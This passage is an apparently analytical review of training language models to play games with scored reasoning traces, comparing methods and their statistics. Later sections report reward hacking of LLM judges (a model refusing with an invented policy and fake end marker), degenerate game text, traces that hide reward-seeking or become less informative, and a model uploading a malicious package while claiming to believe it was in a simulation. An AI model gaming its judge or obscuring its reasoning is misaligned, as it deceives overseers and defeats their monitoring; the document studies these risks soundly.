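For each of their three games, He and colleagues trained two players, one for each role, as separate adapters (small sets of trainable weights) on Qwen3-4B. In Tic-Tac-Toe the players faced a search bot that chooses moves by running either 100 or 1,000 simulations of how the game might continue. In Kuhn poker they faced a bot that plays an equilibrium strategy, and in Mini Hanabi they played with each other. The same players then played three harder games that they had not played in training: Connect Four, Leduc Hold'em and Simple Hanabi. Each result is an average over more than 500 games.

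The main competing methods are *SPIRAL* and *MARSHAL*, which each train a single model to play both roles without a reasoning score. In the table, higher scores are better, and the first mover's score comes before the slash.

| Game and opponent | Qwen3-4B | SPIRAL | MARSHAL | Strat-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-Tac-Toe, 100 simulations | 65.24 / 69.56 | 70.45 / 69.77 | 73.47 / 81.55 | 90.77 / 81.84 |
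| Tic-Tac-Toe, 1,000 simulations | 66.78 / 68.97 | 74.20 / 67.84 | 76.10 / 81.22 | 77.60 / 73.12 |
| Kuhn poker | 70.71 / 70.15 | 58.01 / 69.38 | 75.05 / 73.94 | 94.04 / 90.47 |
| Mini Hanabi | 58.47 | 62.65 | 77.14 | 80.19 |
| Connect Four, 10 simulations (unseen) | 63.20 / 57.01 | 68.00 / 60.85 | 66.98 / 69.94 | 70.39 / 70.26 |
| Connect Four, 100 simulations (unseen) | 62.77 / 58.39 | 68.71 / 59.24 | 70.67 / 67.00 | 75.93 / 69.26 |
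| Leduc Hold'em (unseen) | 61.35 / 56.18 | 56.21 / 55.85 | 66.42 / 69.22 | 70.12 / 66.64 |
| Simple Hanabi (unseen) | 55.53 | 55.55 | 65.65 | 68.63 |

*Strat-Reasoner* scored higher than the untrained model in every result, by an average of 17 points in the training games and 11 in the unseen ones. It scored higher than *MARSHAL* in twelve of the fourteen results, with an average lead of 7 points in the training games and 2 in the unseen ones. Most of that lead comes from playing first against the weaker Tic-Tac-Toe bot and from both roles in Kuhn poker. Over the other eleven results, the lead averages about one point. *Strat-Reasoner* fell furthest behind *MARSHAL* when playing second against the stronger Tic-Tac-Toe bot, where it scored 73.12 to *MARSHAL*'s 81.22. Two larger models without this training, Gemma3-12B and Qwen3-32B, also scored higher than *Strat-Reasoner* there.

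Some of the smaller gaps could be luck. If the scores run from 0 to 100, a single game's score has a standard deviation of at most 50. The standard error is then at most 2.2 points for an average over 500 games, and at most 3.2 points for the difference between two players. The 3-point leads in the two Hanabi games are therefore only suggestive, but chance in the test games is unlikely to explain the 8-point deficit.

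The scale is hard to interpret. In Connect Four, *Strat-Reasoner*'s model, moving first, scored 5.5 points more against the bot that ran ten times as many simulations than against the other bot. *Strat-Reasoner* may have rescaled the results separately for each opponent, but it does not give the formula. In Kuhn poker, the best possible average result against the equilibrium bot is a loss of 1/18 of a chip for the first player and a gain of 1/18 for the second. On a scale from -2 to +2 chips, those results would score 49 and 51. A score of 94 must therefore come from a scale on which roughly breaking even is nearly perfect, so a lead of 19 points may be worth only a small fraction of a chip.

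The lead in Tic-Tac-Toe depends heavily on the opponent. He and colleagues used the 100-simulation bot to decide when to stop training and again in the final test. When moving first, their model led *MARSHAL*'s by 17 points against this bot but by only 1.5 against the stronger one. Its first-mover score was 13 points lower against the stronger bot, while those of the other three models in the table were slightly higher. Choosing when to stop training can hardly explain a 17-point lead by itself, but much of what this player learned seems to work only against weak search.

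### What else changed besides the score?

*MARSHAL* is the closest comparison because He and colleagues reused its starting model, training games, game prompts and method of centring returns. They also added a reasoning template, a separate adapter for each role, extra traces at every turn and the reasoning score, any of which could have helped.

Using a separate adapter for each role makes the task easier. The first player in Kuhn poker faces six decisions, because it may hold any of three cards and may be either opening or responding to a bet after checking. The second player also faces six, so a shared model has to learn all twelve. He et al. tested each adapter in the role it had trained for and note that their players do best that way. They describe play in the other role as competitive but give no figures for it.

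The rivals may also have had more to learn, because Yuan and colleagues trained both single-game specialists and a generalist that plays all three games, and it is unclear which the comparison uses. *SPIRAL* is an even weaker baseline. Liu and colleagues trained it on a negotiation game instead of Hanabi, starting from a version of the model without instruction training. As first mover in Kuhn poker, one of its own training games, it scored 13 points below the untrained Qwen3-4B, so beating it there proves little.

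In the Mini Hanabi ablation, the version that kept the template but had no reasoning score did not exceed what He and colleagues call "baseline levels", presumably those of the untrained model. The table compares the designs, assuming that the version without scores kept the separate adapters:

| | MARSHAL | Strat-Reasoner without scores | Strat-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning template | no | yes | yes |
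| Separate adapter for each role | no | yes | yes |
| Extra traces and reasoning scores | no | no | yes |
| Mini Hanabi | 77.14 | no better than the baseline | 80.19 |

In this set-up, the template and separate adapters were not enough to produce the gain without the scores. This is evidence in the scores' favour, but it does not separate the effect of their content from that of the extra sampling. Shuffling the scores among turns, like Wang's placebos, would separate the two. He and colleagues also report that increasing the number of micro-rollouts from one to two clearly helped, while adding more made little difference. A single trace has nothing to be compared with, so this is probably another comparison between training with and without a usable score.

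The failure of the version without scores is surprising, because *MARSHAL* gained 19 points over the untrained model in the same game without any reasoning score. Something in the template or the separate adapters seems to have made it harder to learn from results. One possible reason is that Hanabi partners need shared conventions, such as which hints mean "play this card now". A single model playing both roles already shares its conventions, while two adapters have to learn each other's. The reasoning score rewards each player for knowing what its partner meant, so it may mainly fix a problem that the separate adapters created. Adding the score to *MARSHAL* would test this explanation, but nobody has reported such a run.

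No ablation covers the competitive games, so the large leads in poker could have any of these causes. The theoretical case for the score is also weakest in poker, because a good opponent bets partly at random. Role-specific training is at least as plausible an explanation for those leads as the score.

### Does the benefit reach mathematics and code?

The reasoning scores in *STRATAGEM* are meant to help outside games too. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on Tic-Tac-Toe, Kuhn poker and a negotiation game, then tested it on problems unrelated to the games. They also ran *SPIRAL* with its official code. The last column gives Liu and colleagues' published results for *SPIRAL*. All scores are percentages.

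| Benchmark | Problems | Untrained | SPIRAL, rerun | STRATAGEM | SPIRAL, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 19.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| AMC 2023 | 40 | 50.0 | 45.0 | 60.0 | 61.6 |
| MATH500 | 500 | 65.8 | 71.0 | 76.0 | 78.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 675 | 33.3 | 34.7 | 39.9 | 41.8 |
| HumanEval (code) | 164 | 67.9 | 77.4 | 77.9 | not tested |

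The doubling on AIME 2024 means that the model solved six problems instead of three. If two models are equally good, a problem that only one of them solves is equally likely to be solved by either. Even if *STRATAGEM* solved the original three and three more, there would be a 1 in 8 chance of it being the one to solve all three extra problems. AIME scores also vary by this much between similar models. Four versions of *MARSHAL*, trained on different games, solved between 10 and 13 of the 30 problems, while their untrained model solved 11. The combined results from all three competitions are more persuasive, with *STRATAGEM* solving 34 of 100 problems and the *SPIRAL* rerun solving 23.

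For code, the reasoning scores added almost nothing. *STRATAGEM* scored 10 points higher than the untrained model on HumanEval but only half a point higher than the *SPIRAL* rerun, which was trained on game results alone. That half point is less than one problem.

A bigger doubt is that *STRATAGEM*'s lead over *SPIRAL* may reflect a poor run of *SPIRAL*. *SPIRAL* averaged 44.5% over eight benchmarks in its own paper, but its rerun averaged only 37.5% on the same benchmarks, against 43.3% for *STRATAGEM*. The two runs of *SPIRAL* differed by 7 points, more than *STRATAGEM*'s 6-point lead over the weaker run. Different test procedures are unlikely to explain the difference, because the untrained model averaged about the same in both papers (34.0% and 33.1%). This doesn't show that the reasoning scores are useless.

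A second experiment, starting from the instruction-trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, somewhat supports *STRATAGEM*, which beat *SPIRAL* on all five benchmarks tested. The margins were two problems on AIME 2024, three on AMC 2023, 2.8 points on MATH500 and less on the other two.

Feng and colleagues ablated only the evolution reward, which scores how the reasoning develops during a game. They did not test the evolution reward without the transferability coefficient. The evidence for the coefficient is that the version with the coefficient alone beat *SPIRAL*, and that comparison again depends on the low-scoring rerun.

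*STRATAGEM* tested playing strength in three unseen games against Gemini 2.0 Flash. The win rate rose from 0.15 with *SPIRAL* to 0.35 with *STRATAGEM* in Snake, from 0.76 to 0.96 in the dice game Pig, and from 0.72 to 0.80 in a game of deception. The paper reports ten matches per game, so a gain of 0.20 would be two matches. But ten matches cannot produce a win rate of 0.76, even if draws count as half, so either the number of matches or the measure must differ from what the paper describes.

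### Do models learn to please the judge?

A model that trains on a judge's scores can improve its reasoning or learn to write text that the judge overrates. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), a different team from *SPIRAL*'s, separated these two outcomes in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using ordinary chat requests. They treated scores from a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the truth. It scored about 164,000 answers on a scale from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores. Some of these small judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. The team then trained three chat models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on a small judge's scores for up to 1,200 steps, and gpt-oss-120b scored their answers to 1,000 new requests.

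When the judges did not reason, most of the chat models eventually earned the top mark of 9 from their own judge, while their marks from gpt-oss-120b rose and then fell. This happened with every judge from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, though it happened later with larger judges. A penalty for drifting from the original model did not prevent it.

With the reasoning judges, the scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising, and rose quickly after 700 to 1,000 steps, but the answers had become useless. Asked for 350 words on habits that lead to success, the trained Llama-3.1-8B refused, citing a platform policy. It then added a fake end-of-response marker, praised the refusal and invented a policy that banned exactly this request. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in all of the more than 100 answers they inspected. gpt-oss-120b failed to detect the trick even after they rewrote its instructions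 to target it. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, a different judge, GPT-4.1, preferred this model's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's 89.6% of the time.

How well a judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b before training did not predict the outcome. In the table, 100 means perfect agreement:

| Judge | Agreement | Final marks from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with a rubric for each request | 89.7 | low |
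| 4B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b | 85.9 | high, for deceptive answers |
| 4B, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning alone | 85.1 | low |

This weakens the checks that both game-playing teams ran on their judges. Feng et al. and He et al. each show that several models give similar scores to the same text. Such agreement is weak evidence that the scores are reliable for text that a model has learned to write because it scores well, and the Arena-Hard result shows that one trick can fool several judges.

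The judge in *Strat-Reasoner* has 4 billion parameters and gives its score without reasoning, so it resembles the judges that failed. The method reduces the risk of failure by giving the score a small weight relative to the game's result, stopping training when play gets worse, and asking the judge only to compare two short phrases. But the player writes one of those phrases, and it goes straight into the judge's prompt, so the player could in principle learn to include words that raise the score regardless of what the opponent intended.

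A program could partly check whether the player is exploiting the judge by comparing each predicted move with the opponent's actual move. The player would be doing so if the judge's scores rose while the share of correct predictions stayed flat. He and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

The judge in *STRATAGEM* is easier to exploit because it reads whole traces and rewards a style. Human ratings offer some reassurance. Five people who did not know which model had written each trace rated *STRATAGEM*'s traces 4.06 out of 5 for abstraction and 4.18 for progression, compared with 3.24 and 3.08 for *SPIRAL*. The model had therefore learned the style that the rubric describes, rather than merely a crude trick. These ratings do not show whether the reasoning was correct.

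### What happens when only results count?

Training without a reasoning judge can also reward bad text. In *One Model, All Roles*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to play every participant in a conversation. One task was Werewolf, a game in which a few secret werewolves try to avoid being voted out by the villagers. Players on the winning side got a reward of 1 and the losers got 0, with a discount for players eliminated early. One side always wins, however badly everyone plays, so poor turns regularly earned credit. The models repeated the game's instructions, mixed languages and wrote other degenerate text. Jiang and colleagues call this reward hacking and report that training easily failed unless they took steps against it.

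They began with supervised training on games by human experts and stopped training early if the text deteriorated. They also had GPT-5 check that each turn was natural, properly formatted and at least somewhat reasoned. A turn that failed the check got a turn-level reward of zero, even if its side won. Because the judge can only withhold reward, making a passing turn look more impressive does not raise its reward, so the model has less to gain from exploiting the judge than it would with a graded score.

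The werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72% when the trained model played them. Jiang and colleagues did not test the three remedies separately, so the contribution of the GPT-5 check is unknown. They also report better social skills in negotiations and other conversations, but for those tasks GPT-5 supplied the training reward and a version of GPT-5 graded the results. The win rate is better evidence because the rules of the game determine who wins.

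Rewarding only results can also make reasoning shrink. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with half a billion parameters on Sokoban. Its reasoning traces shrank from 307 tokens to 105 after 100 steps and 90 after 200. On a simpler task, choosing between two options with different risks, they shrank from 66 tokens to 18. Some traces that earned high rewards were incoherent or described things that were not there. Wang and colleagues suspect that delayed rewards cannot distinguish sound reasoning from successful trial and error, and they call for rewards that take the reasoning into account.

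This is the strongest observation in favour of scoring traces, but their comparison with agents trained to act without reasoning complicates it. The figures are success rates in percent:

| Trained on | Tested on | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two options | Same task, new names | 100.00 | 81.25 |
| Two options | Names that suggest the wrong choice | 67.58 | 56.25 |
| Sokoban | Sokoban | 21.48 | 20.73 |
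| Sokoban | Sokoban with new symbols | 18.75 | 26.17 |
| Sokoban | Larger Sokoban | 2.34 | 2.73 |
| Sokoban | Frozen Lake | 19.92 | 19.53 |

Reasoning helped on the simple task, where training on results alone had already produced a perfect score in the first test. In Sokoban, where the reasoning traces shortened most, agents without reasoning did about as well or better. Traces with higher scores would improve play only if the model could turn better reasoning into better moves, and a model this small may not be able to. Wang and colleagues penalised missing or badly formatted reasoning but never scored its content, so their experiment shows the problem but doesn't test whether scoring the content would fix it.

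The filtering in their follow-up, *RAGEN-2*, needs no judge. Training only on the prompts whose results varied most raised success rates and kept the reasoning more specific to each prompt. To check that this variation was responsible, Wang and colleagues sorted the prompts into four groups by the variance of their rewards and trained a separate model on each group. Success rates and the link between prompt and reasoning both declined steadily from the group with the most variance to the group with the least. Changing the strength of the usual penalties had much less effect on that link. In Sokoban, filtering also made each training step 26% to 41% faster, whereas reasoning scores require extra traces and judgements. Filtering cannot help when every game in a batch ends the same way, which is where reasoning scores should be most useful. Neither of the two game-playing teams compared its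 scores with filtering.

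## Does scoring the reasoning make it a worse guide to what the model is doing?

A model that bets with a Jack in Kuhn poker may be bluffing, or it may have mistaken the Jack for a King, as the untrained model in *STRATAGEM* did. The bet is the same either way, so a reader can only tell which happened from the model's reasoning trace. If training on a reasoning score stops the trace from reflecting why the model made a move, the model may win more games while its explanations become useless for understanding its play.

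People who supervise language models read traces for similar reasons. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy because it helps the company catch misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), reading the reasoning can be far more effective than watching only what a model does. A supervisor can spot a deleted database without the trace, but may need it to tell whether poor work was deliberate or a mistake.

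A trace is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the move, and legible if a reader can follow it. "I bet because a Jack can only win if the opponent folds" is legible, but it is unfaithful if the model bets with every card out of habit. *Strat-Reasoner* scores accuracy, which differs from both properties. A player can be right about its opponent and still choose its move for some other reason. Definitions also vary between papers. *FaithRL* (2026) calls reasoning faithful when it covers the evidence, even if a mistake at the end makes the answer wrong.

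### What *Strat-Reasoner* takes on trust

In the formula for the reasoning score, He and colleagues label the opponent's text "GroundTruth". Two of the three comparisons use what the opponent wrote about its intent and expectations, and only the third uses a move it made. The judge's instructions refer to the opponent's "actual stated intent", as if stated and actual intent were the same.

Suppose O writes that it is trying to block a diagonal, but really takes corners whenever it can. X will lose marks if it correctly describes this habit and gain them if it guesses O's phrase. Training doesn't reward O for describing itself correctly, nor does it directly reward O for misleading X, which never sees the description during the game. But the advantage applies to every token of the turn, so O's description of its intent can drift as training changes everything else. Both players also start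 from the same model, so their phrases may match partly because they share writing habits.

A model's stated beliefs can be poor evidence outside games too. Anthropic's 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents describes how its model Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. The model repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence in its environment that it was on the real internet. The trace alone cannot show whether this belief led to the upload or was only an excuse for it.

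*Strat-Reasoner* also shapes the traces in ways that have nothing to do with the opponent. The prompt tells players to be concise and not to revisit earlier sentences, and warns that a badly formatted or overlong response loses the game at once. The reward includes a separate penalty for length:

$$0.5 \cdot \min\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{l - 11}{2048 - 11}\right)$$

where $l$ is the length of the response, presumably in tokens. As printed, the penalty is zero up to a length of 2,048, and a response of 3,000 loses 0.23. Most turns in a simple game should escape it.

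The ban on self-correction could matter more. A trace in which a player changes its mind is tedious to read, but it shows which options the player considered and why it dropped them. If the model learned to write only the final version, the trace would be easier to read but would leave out this information. The instruction does not seem to have had much effect in the Tic-Tac-Toe turn that He and colleagues print, where the model repeatedly writes "wait" and changes direction.

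### Would a different belief lead to a different move?

He et al. call reasoning "the actual driver of complex behaviors" in strategic games, though they note that the same reasoning doesn't always produce the same move. They report no test of whether the move depends on the fields in the template. In the printed turn, the move probably doesn't depend on them, because the model concludes that X(1,2) is correct before it fills in any of the fields, including what it writes about the opponent.

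One could test this by changing a single field and letting the model continue. Kuhn poker would suit this test better than the Tic-Tac-Toe turn, where the winning move is best whatever O intends. Suppose the first player holds the Queen, checks and then faces a bet. It should call if the opponent is bluffing with the Jack and fold if the opponent has the King.

The tester takes a trace in which OpponentIntent reads "betting a strong King", cuts it off just after that field and has the model finish the turn 200 times. Then the tester does the same with two altered versions. One is a paraphrase, such as "getting paid for the King", and the other is the opposite belief, "bluffing with the Jack". These are invented results that would show a clear dependence:

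| OpponentIntent | Share of calls |
|---|---|
| Original: betting a strong King | 20% |
| Paraphrase: getting paid for the King | 25% |
| Opposite: bluffing with the Jack | 75% |

With 200 continuations for each version, the standard error of the difference between two rates is at most 5 percentage points. The 5-point effect of the paraphrase could therefore be chance, but the 55-point effect of the opposite belief is too large for that.

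If the free reasoning above the template already contains "so I should fold", the model may follow that and ignore the altered field. The tester should therefore run a second version without the free reasoning. If the field affects the move only in this version, then in normal play the field describes a decision the model has already made. That description may still be accurate, which the tester could check by altering the free reasoning instead and seeing whether the field and the move change together.

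Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list three kinds of related test that researchers have used on other tasks: checking whether a trace mentions a hint that influenced the answer, editing the trace, and using the trace to predict what the model would do with a different input. Work surveyed in *Of Chains and Gains* (2026) found that cutting the trace short often leaves the answer unchanged, and that models follow a corrupted step less often after training for reasoning.

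The second of these findings is hard to interpret because a model that ignores a corrupted step may have noticed the mistake. The poker test avoids this problem. A player with the Queen cannot tell from its own card whether the opponent holds the Jack or the King, so neither version of the field is an obvious error.

Researchers could learn what the reasoning score does by running the test on the starting model and on players trained with and without the score. The altered belief might change 50% of the moves before training and 10% after training with the score. That drop would make the score suspect only if the altered belief still changed more than 10% of the moves in players trained without it.

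### Agreement and conflict with the game

Training on results alone is not a safe default, because the policy gradient changes the trace even when no judge reads it. Yan and Hewitt tested what happens when the reward for the output is wrong. In one task, the prompt set a word limit but the reward favoured answers that exceeded it. The models learned to write answers up to three times too long, while their traces mostly discussed how to stay within the limit. Across three tasks and three models, training with the wrong reward produced the unwanted behaviour 87% of the time, against 5% with the right one. A second model that read the traces detected only 18% of these cases.

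Games largely avoid this problem, because the prompt asks the player to win and the game rewards winning. Scoring the reasoning partly brings it back. The prompt in *Strat-Reasoner* asks for the best action and doesn't mention that training also rewards predicting the opponent. As described earlier, such a score could favour bluffing with every Jack, because the opponent's reply to a bluff is easier to predict. If Yan and Hewitt's result carries over, a player trained this way would keep explaining its bluffs as good poker.

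Their remedy was to have a language model infer a description of the reward from the outputs and rewards seen in training, and to add that description to the prompt. References to the reward began to appear in the models' traces, and detection improved by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. This would be easy to apply to game-playing models, because the trainer already knows the reward and could write it into the prompt.

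Yan and Hewitt also cite work by Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) in which traces became obscured when the reward for reasoning conflicted with the reward for the output. This suggests sorting reasoning scores by whether high-scoring reasoning also helps the model earn the reward for its output. In Mini Hanabi, the two rewards mostly agree. A player that understands why its partner gave a hint will play better and has no reason to conceal that understanding. In Kuhn poker, the rewards agree less, as the bluffs with the Jack show.

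Penalising a model for writing disapproved thoughts can hide a behaviour without removing it. If a judge marked down every trace containing a plan to deceive, in a game where successful bluffs win chips, the player would get the most reward by bluffing without writing that it was bluffing. Because of this risk, OpenAI's 2025 paper *CoT Monitoring* suggested that developers may have to accept some drawbacks and avoid strong optimisation pressure on the reasoning. The score in *Strat-Reasoner* rates what a player believes about its opponent and doesn't penalise the player's own intentions, so a player can write that it is bluffing without lowering its score.

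I would expect this to make the score one of the safer kinds.

 The main risk is that its traces become vague or formulaic, and a reader can at least see that happening.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic reported in 2026

Both companies treat grading traces as something to avoid. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the company is "fairly confident" that training put no significant direct grading pressure on the model's reasoning. Astra's traces still revealed less about its behaviour than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the decline came from shorter traces, some of them empty or nearly empty, and in most tests the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer traces. The gap remained in one set of health questions, where a controlled change to the question shifted Astra's answers but the traces gave reasons that seemed independent of the change.

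Hiding the traces from judges was therefore not enough to keep the traces informative. OpenAI is now investigating training that encourages informative traces without giving the model an incentive to obscure them.

Anthropic has had trouble keeping its models' reasoning traces out of the reward. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed about 8% of traces to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected two earlier models. In its risk update for Mythos Preview, Anthropic acknowledged errors in its training and monitoring processes. It did not think they posed significant safety risks for that model, but wrote that the same standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable ones. The brokerage Webull reports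 that Anthropic later estimated that at least 2.7% of training episodes for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were affected, and that new controls are meant to bring the figure below 0.1%.

*Strat-Reasoner* deliberately scores part of the trace at every turn. That matters little for a small model that only plays Tic-Tac-Toe, since nobody relies on its traces to prevent harm. It would matter more if a developer used the same method to train a general-purpose agent.

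### Rewarding the link between the trace and the move

Some researchers think that developers should train for informative traces as well as protect them from judges. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a trace for how much it reveals about the output that follows. The trainer samples $n$ traces for the same prompt, each with its output, and works out $p_{ik}$, the probability of output $i$ after trace $k$. The reward compares the output's probability after its own trace with its average probability after all of them:

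$$r_i = \frac{1}{L_i}\,\log\frac{p_{ii}}{(p_{i1} + p_{i2} + \dots + p_{in})/n}$$

Here $L_i$ is the length of the output in tokens. Suppose the player with the Queen in the earlier example makes a move that is a single token. In one trace, the player concludes that the opponent is bluffing, and it then calls with probability 0.9. In the other, it concludes that the opponent has the King, and it then calls with probability 0.1. If the player calls after the first trace, the reward is $\log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59$, close to the maximum of $\log 2 = 0.69$ for two traces. If the player instead calls with probability 0.9 after either trace, the reward is zero, because the trace made no difference to the probability of calling.

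No judge decides which thoughts are acceptable, so the model has no particular thought to avoid. Anwar and colleagues apply the reward only to the trace's tokens. They also limit how much the output after a given trace can change, so that the trace's wording keeps its meaning.

Training GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter traces made the traces less informative, and the new reward was then used to repair them. A language model rated each trace from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer). The score is the geometric mean of the two ratings, so a trace rated 4 for legibility and 1 for coverage scores 2.

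| Questions | Before shortening | After shortening | Loss recovered | Token savings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 3.794 | 3.480 | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.958 | 3.872 | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME | 3.869 | 3.628 | 23.6% | 72.5% |

The effects are small in absolute terms. On GPQA-Diamond, whose questions most resemble those used in training, the repair added about 0.18 points on the four-point scale. Still, the result shows that training on a reward for the trace can make it more informative, with a modest increase in length. Anwar and colleagues also report gains for models whose traces had not been shortened.

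One weakness of this reward in games is that a trace containing only "I will call" predicts the move perfectly without explaining it. The reward also needs care when one move is obvious, such as X's win in the Tic-Tac-Toe turn. Every sensible trace there leads to the same square, so the rewards are all close to zero. Anwar and colleagues normalise rewards within each group, which could turn tiny differences into full-sized updates.

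Simpler rewards for consistency have had mixed results. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. Training on accuracy alone often made their traces less faithful. Rewarding models only when the answer was right and the trace supported it helped keep the two consistent. But training collapsed onto shortcuts, and the models did not learn to distinguish valid from invalid reasoning. A game-playing model could find a similar shortcut by stating an intent so broad that any move would fit it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports more success with changes to training that make the information behind an answer pass through the trace, which made the models' use of shortcuts easier to see.

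A trainer could also use the formula from Anwar and colleagues purely as a measurement. *Strat-Reasoner* already samples two traces at every turn, so the only extra work is computing the probability of each move after the other trace. If the measured value in positions with more than one reasonable move fell during training with the reasoning score but held steady without it, the score would be weakening the link between what the player writes and what it does.
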